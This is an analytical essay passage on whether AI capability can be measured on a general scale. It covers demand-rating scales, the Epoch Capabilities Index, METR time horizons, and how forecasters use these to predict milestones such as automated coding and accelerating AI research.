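Of the three methods, triangulation gives the clearest abilities but requires the most expert work. General Scales gives named abilities for a far wider range of questions, but the names depend on the rubrics. The observational scaling laws method doesn't name abilities, but that may not matter to a company that wants only to forecast an average score.

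### Are the scales arbitrary?

People chose the 18 scales, and they developed most of the capability scales from Hernández-Orallo and Vold's list of 14 abilities. They also kept much the same rule for telling abilities apart, but that rule doesn't show that a model could have a lot of one ability without much of another.

Zhou and colleagues found that six of the 19 ratings predicted success almost as well as all of them, with an average loss of 0.01 to 0.03. The prediction results therefore don't establish that there are 18 separate abilities. The researchers reasonably reply that a scale may be uninformative now and matter later. They say the reasoning scales, for example, may not have distinguished models well until models trained to reason at length appeared. They also tried two other ways of classifying items, including Bloom's classification of educational goals, and found that both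 predicted less well.

The levels are harder to defend. Zhou and colleagues want level 4 to mean roughly the same thing on every scale, so they use a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve an item at level l, or one in 1,000 at level 4. But they suggest that the Sally–Anne test, which most five-year-olds pass, may be level 4 for understanding other minds. In this test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. The researchers say that future work could calibrate the scales properly. Until then, the order of the levels within a scale is more trustworthy than comparisons between scales, such as a claim that a model's social understanding is higher than its logical reasoning.

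Another worry is that GPT-4o rated the items and was also one of the 15 models tested. Its successes were the easiest to predict, with an AUROC of 0.88. If GPT-4o gives high ratings to items that language models tend to fail, regardless of the rubric, the ratings would predict success without measuring the named demands. The researchers repeated the rating with DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company, and got similar agreement with people and similar predictions. A quirk of GPT-4o is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the two models could share a bias.

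### Does good prediction show that the abilities exist?

The random forest doesn't use a model's ability profile. It learns from the demand ratings and the model's past results, so its accuracy supports the ratings more directly than it supports the claim that a model has, for instance, a logical reasoning ability of 4.3. The profiles also depend on which items the researchers collected. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that even after they discard items with higher demands on other scales, the estimates depend on which demands tend to occur together in their collection. If most items that need advanced natural science also need a lot of logic, a model that is weak at logic will seem weak at natural science too.

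A random forest that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability, none of which is a mental ability, still predicted success fairly well. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that benchmarks distort scores by including familiar items, items that bundle many simple tasks, and items that are easy to guess. The result also means that a good AUROC isn't enough to show that the other scales measure what their names suggest.

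Successful prediction on new benchmarks is the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl asked for, though it wouldn't satisfy Borsboom. Zhou and colleagues claim more than a stable set of relations, because they call their explanations causal. They say, for example, that lowering the DeepSeek model's quantitative ability from 4.5 to 3 would hardly affect its GSM8K score, while lowering it to 1 would affect the score greatly.

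Researchers could test the profiles by changing the items, since they can't adjust a single ability inside a model. They could rewrite GSM8K problems to raise the quantitative demand from 2 to 5 while keeping the wording, length and other demands as similar as possible. The profile implies that the DeepSeek model should then solve fewer than half of them, and that a model with an ability of 7 should still solve most. Rewording the problems without changing any demand should leave both models' scores about the same. If these predictions held for many abilities and models, the profiles would be hard to dismiss as just another way of summarizing scores. If scores fell just as much after rewording alone, the models would be responding to something that the scales don't measure.

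## Does forecasting AI progress need a measure of general capability?

Zhou and colleagues tested their demand ratings on existing questions, but a forecaster wants to know what the models of 2028 will do. No benchmark includes the outcomes that matter most to her, such as an AI system that runs a company's research without human help. She also can't extend the trend on one benchmark for long, because the best models soon score close to the maximum. She has to combine results from successive benchmarks into one trend on a common scale, then judge which point on that scale corresponds to the outcome. If this is right, every long-range forecaster relies, openly or not, on something like general capability.

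Like the argument that science needs ability claims, this one could establish a need without showing that any existing score meets it.

### How quickly benchmarks run out

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) systematically studied benchmark saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, think most saturate within years or even months. The corrected top tier of FrontierMath lasted about three months.

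Another case from 2026 involves tasks that a model has to answer without first writing out any reasoning. Researchers measured the time horizon on these tasks, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Using results up to April 2026, they forecast that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Then they tested GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra's horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, though anything from 8 minutes to an hour is possible because Astra came close to saturating the set of tasks. Even 8 minutes would exceed the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

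A benchmark can also be too hard to be informative. Ho and colleagues point out that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, though GPT-2 is a much better model.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues built a common scale from 38 benchmarks and 179 models. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores climb as capability rises. This is item response theory with a whole benchmark in place of each question.

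Here is an invented example with two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 90% | 10% |
| Model C | not tested | 50% |

On the easy benchmark, B's odds of success are 9 to 1 and A's are 1 to 1, so B is ln 9, or 2.2 units, above A. The same calculation on the hard benchmark puts C 2.2 units above B. C is therefore 4.4 units above A, although they never took the same test. The curve also implies that C would score about 99% on the easy benchmark and A about 1% on the hard one.

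The comparison depends on B having taken both tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and test, and left out models with three or fewer scores. A program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. They gave it no release dates, yet the estimated capability of the leading models rose in roughly a straight line over time, by about 0.55 units a year. The estimates were 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

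The size and zero point of these units are arbitrary, so the researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI applies the same method in its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index, but sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are supposed to be meaningful, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also compares the index to an IQ test and says it is designed to capture a broad underlying capability, so in this case the forecaster states the construct explicitly.

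To turn an index value back into a score, one needs the curve for a particular benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 142 and a slope of 0.2 per point:

| Model's index | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 130 | 8% |
| 142 | 50% |
| 150 | 83% |
| 160 | 97% |
| 174 | 99.8% |

The 12 points from 130 to 142 raise the score by 42 percentage points, while the 14 points from 160 to 174 raise it by less than three. The model improves at least as much in the higher range, but the benchmark is too easy to measure the improvement there. A harder benchmark would show it.

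A trend on the index can therefore continue after individual benchmarks are exhausted. These are some of the models that led it:

| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The first three values come from Epoch AI, which measures a trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. The last comes from Globaia, which runs a dashboard of AI trends on Epoch AI's data. The rise of 20 points in the last year is well above the earlier trend. Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds results, so a model's value can move by a few points even if nobody has retested it. Individual values are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, a width equal to about half a year's progress at 14 points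 a year.

### How well does the scale predict other results?

The formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures measure fit more than prediction, because the capabilities were estimated partly from the same scores.

Ho and colleagues made a harder test with time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They chose about 60% of the models METR had tested, fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and checked it on the rest. The line was

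time horizon = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

in minutes, or about three hours for GPT-5. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the held-out models. When they tried the same thing with one benchmark at a time, the median was 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath alone reached 97%, but with only about ten models, which makes a high figure easy to get by luck. This is reasonable evidence that a combined scale predicts better than a typical single benchmark. The time horizon comes mostly from software tasks, though, so it isn't evidence about every kind of work.

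Extending the line gives a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028, which they convert to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this forecast naive and show that a similar line drawn in September 2024 would have been slightly too low over the next year because reasoning models were about to arrive. The current trend has probably been too low as well. Starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, growth of 14 points a year leads to about 168 in November 2026 rather than 174.

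### METR's time horizon

METR's measure has units that anyone can understand. People do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then runs the models on the same tasks and fits a curve to their successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(α · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. This is the curve Ho and colleagues use, except that each task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time it takes people.

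Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The model's horizon at 80% reliability is only about 70 minutes, so on the fitted curve it fails one in five tasks that take a person 70 minutes. The 12-hour figure therefore doesn't mean that one can leave the model alone for 12 hours.

The 12-hour estimate has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. To find the task length at which a strong model's success rate falls to one half, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and its suite ran short of these as models improved. By April 2026 the leading estimate was about 17 hours, and Globaia reports that METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The curve still gives estimates above 16 hours, but they depend on a few long tasks and on the curve's assumed shape.

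*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay published on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how sensitive METR's time horizon is to small changes in success rate. In METR's suite, about six percentage points of extra success correspond to one doubling of the horizon. If the suite had 200 tasks, 12 more successes would double a model's horizon, and a model that already solved 88% of them would have room for only about two more doublings. The essay also reports that changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% success at a shorter task length.

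Changing the tasks also changes the trend. In January, METR (2026) replaced its suite with a larger one. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed.

The two measures give similar rates of progress. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, that is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. Globaia gives METR's doubling time as 129 days, or about 4.2 months.

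### Forecasting an event that hasn't happened

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, needs to connect these scales to outcomes that no benchmark includes. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. At first the group relied on METR's time horizon. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

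The difficulty was that nobody knew which time horizon would be long enough. The forecasters also disagreed about whether horizons would keep doubling at a steady rate or speed up. In August 2026 they therefore began to combine three methods:

- **Time horizon:** they estimate how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to complete, and when models will get there.
- **Coding uplift:** they estimate how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers, and when the figure will be high enough.
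- **Revenue:** they fit a curve that relates the index to the leading AI company's revenue, and guess how much revenue such a company would have when it reached the milestone.

They give uplift the most weight. For a simplified version, Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a target of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one. The uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

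The index links these calculations. In the group's model, it is a straight-line function of the logarithm of effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in software. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index so far. The forecasters can therefore estimate how a slowdown in data centre construction, or faster research due to AI, would change capability, and how that would in turn affect revenue or coding. At least in this case, the forecasters use a general construct, and their forecasts depend on it.

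Three months later the group had new evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on interviews and internal data, including results for unreleased models. On Anthropic's own version of the index, which METR used, scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since then. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate of the ratio between these rates as 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The AI Futures forecasters put these findings into their model, and Globaia reports that all six now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

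### Are all points worth the same?

To support a claim that progress has doubled, a measure must rank the models correctly, and a point gained on it this year must represent as much improvement as a point gained two years ago. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no current measure of AI meets the second requirement.

If each point gained since October 2025 represented half as much ability as an earlier one, Anthropic's 29 points would equal 14.5 of the old ones, and there would have been no acceleration. The scores alone can't rule this out, because the claim that points are equal depends on the logistic curve researchers chose. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data about as well. Changing the curve wouldn't reorder the models much, but it would change the distances between them.

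Slopes create a similar problem. In the example with models A, B and C, if the hard benchmark had a slope of 2 instead of 1, going from 10% to 50% on it would represent 1.1 units of capability instead of 2.2, so the step from B to C would be half as large as the step from A to B. The program can estimate the slopes if enough models are tested on both benchmarks, but it assumes that every benchmark has the same curve apart from its position and steepness.

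A forecaster could rely less on that assumption in two ways, but neither would let her measure how fast general capability is growing. She could use only benchmarks with the same slope. Each unit would then multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark, which makes it a genuine unit, but one that measures success at answering benchmark questions. Or she could assume only that better models score higher. She could then keep all the benchmarks, but the result would be little more than a ranking, which doesn't measure speed. The same improvement would count as one step if a company released it all at once, and as a hundred steps if the company released it as a hundred small upgrades.

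Schools have had this problem when they link tests for different ages to track children's learning. Depending on the method, the same pupils' learning can seem to speed up or slow down as they get older. According to the essay, AI researchers have much less data, with about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, most of them tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

In a practical example of the dispute, Epoch AI finds that the best index score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and sees support for this in a 40% acceleration of METR's horizon that October. The essay offers another explanation, that both scales changed at about that time. Reasoning models arrived together with many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where those models do best. The new benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. The tasks in METR's suite also change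 in kind, from mostly single software actions in the easiest quarter to mostly longer tasks in the rest.

Longer tasks can separate models more sharply. If two models succeed at a single step 95% and 98% of the time, they succeed about 60% and 82% of the time on a task that needs ten such steps in a row. A suite that moves from single steps to long tasks could therefore show faster progress even if the underlying improvement were steady. The essay calls its evidence for this account "far from conclusive", and the account doesn't show that the acceleration wasn't real. But it does mean that the index and the time horizon aren't independent evidence of acceleration.

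METR's finding about Anthropic also depends on how one builds the scale. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. A page of notes titled *Epoch AI* says that Anthropic's version of the index draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and has few links to public results. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) mentions METR's warning that the index covers easily checked tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement.

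Ho and colleagues tested their method of detecting acceleration on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but when they simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time. This rate doesn't apply to METR's result, which comes from a different analysis and has an interval that excludes steady progress. Still, it is a reason to look for other evidence before acting on an apparent acceleration.

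People may well act on a measure of general capability. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. If a company's obligations depend on how fast capability is growing, it matters in practice whether each point on the scale represents the same gain in capability.

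Forecasters can partly answer the y-axis objection. They need only a scale on which the trend has been steady and whose relation to the outcome has been stable, even if its points don't represent equal steps in capability. Stretching the upper part of the index would bend the trend upwards and reduce the revenue that corresponds to each point there, so the two changes would cancel out within the range already observed. They wouldn't cancel out in extrapolations beyond that range, because a straight line on the stretched index is a curve on the original one. The objection is therefore weakest against descriptions of the past and forecasts of a few months, and strongest against claims of acceleration and forecasts that go far beyond the data.

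### Uneven models and invented quantities

Ho and colleagues say it is "of course not the case" that a single number can cleanly capture a model's capabilities. They use one to see how well the simplest method would work. The method overpredicts Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified and underpredicts Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. Epoch AI found the same contrast when it looked for a second component in benchmark scores.

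The unevenness matters more for some outcomes than for others. Automated research probably needs both coding and judgment about which experiments are worth running. As with the legal question that needed both reasoning and knowledge, great strength in one may not make up for weakness in the other. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, and the AI Futures forecasters model "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, separately from coding. Separating abilities in this way improves the forecast, but what is measured is then less general.

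Predictive success also doesn't establish that general capability exists. Like Cronbach and Meehl's investigator, a forecaster can use the index without saying what it measures, but then she can't explain why its relation to the outcome should hold for a new type of model. If she extends the trend line to 2028, she assumes that it will, and believing in a real underlying ability would be one reason to assume so. It would then be circular to cite the forecast's usefulness as evidence for that belief.

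### Forecasting the outcome itself

A forecaster might instead drop the index and extrapolate the trend in the outcome she cares about. Revenue is the obvious candidate, since customers pay for what models do for them and companies record the amounts. Todd (2026) finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times so far in 2026.

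Todd attributes much of that apparent acceleration to the faster-growing company making up a larger share of the total. OpenAI's revenue has been multiplying by three to four each year, and Anthropic's by ten. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue goes from 11 to 45, then to 222.5, then to about 1,429. The total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Revenue also depends on prices and competition, and Todd thinks competition from open models is likely to keep prices below what the products are worth. A forecaster therefore still has to decide what revenue shows about AI, even though money has exact units.

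A forecaster can extend the revenue trend without a theory of ability. If revenue rises tenfold with every 15 points on the index, and the index rises 15 points a year, she gets the same forecast from the revenue trend alone. The index becomes useful when she expects something to change, such as the growth of computing power, and wants to know how much revenue will change as a result. She then needs some quantity that links the cause to the outcome, and a general measure of capability is one choice.

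A forecaster may not need a general measure to predict a specific outcome. Ho and colleagues themselves suggest that it may be better to extrapolate from a benchmark's own results when models' strengths on it differ from their overall capability. Coding uplift is a narrower measure of this kind, and a great advantage of it is that the target is on the same scale as the data. An Automated Coder is by definition a system that makes human engineers unnecessary, and the forecasters can estimate how much uplift that implies more confidently than anyone can estimate the corresponding value on a general index.

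But even the uplift forecast, which was about engineers' speed, used the index and so relied on a judgment about general capability. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, estimated uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one had therefore risen twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures forecasters thought this was too fast to continue, because Anthropic's latest model had arrived ahead of the company's long-term trend on its version of the index. They recalculated as if the model had been on the trend and got a doubling time of about three and a half months.

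By October, employees estimated in surveys that the newest internal model made them 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into informal polls and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. A forecaster who uses a capability index instead has to guess how it relates to automated research, even though the index is well measured. Uplift is clearly related to automated research, so replacing employees' self-reports with experiments that compare engineers working with and without AI would reduce her reliance on a measure of general capability more than any improvement to the index would.
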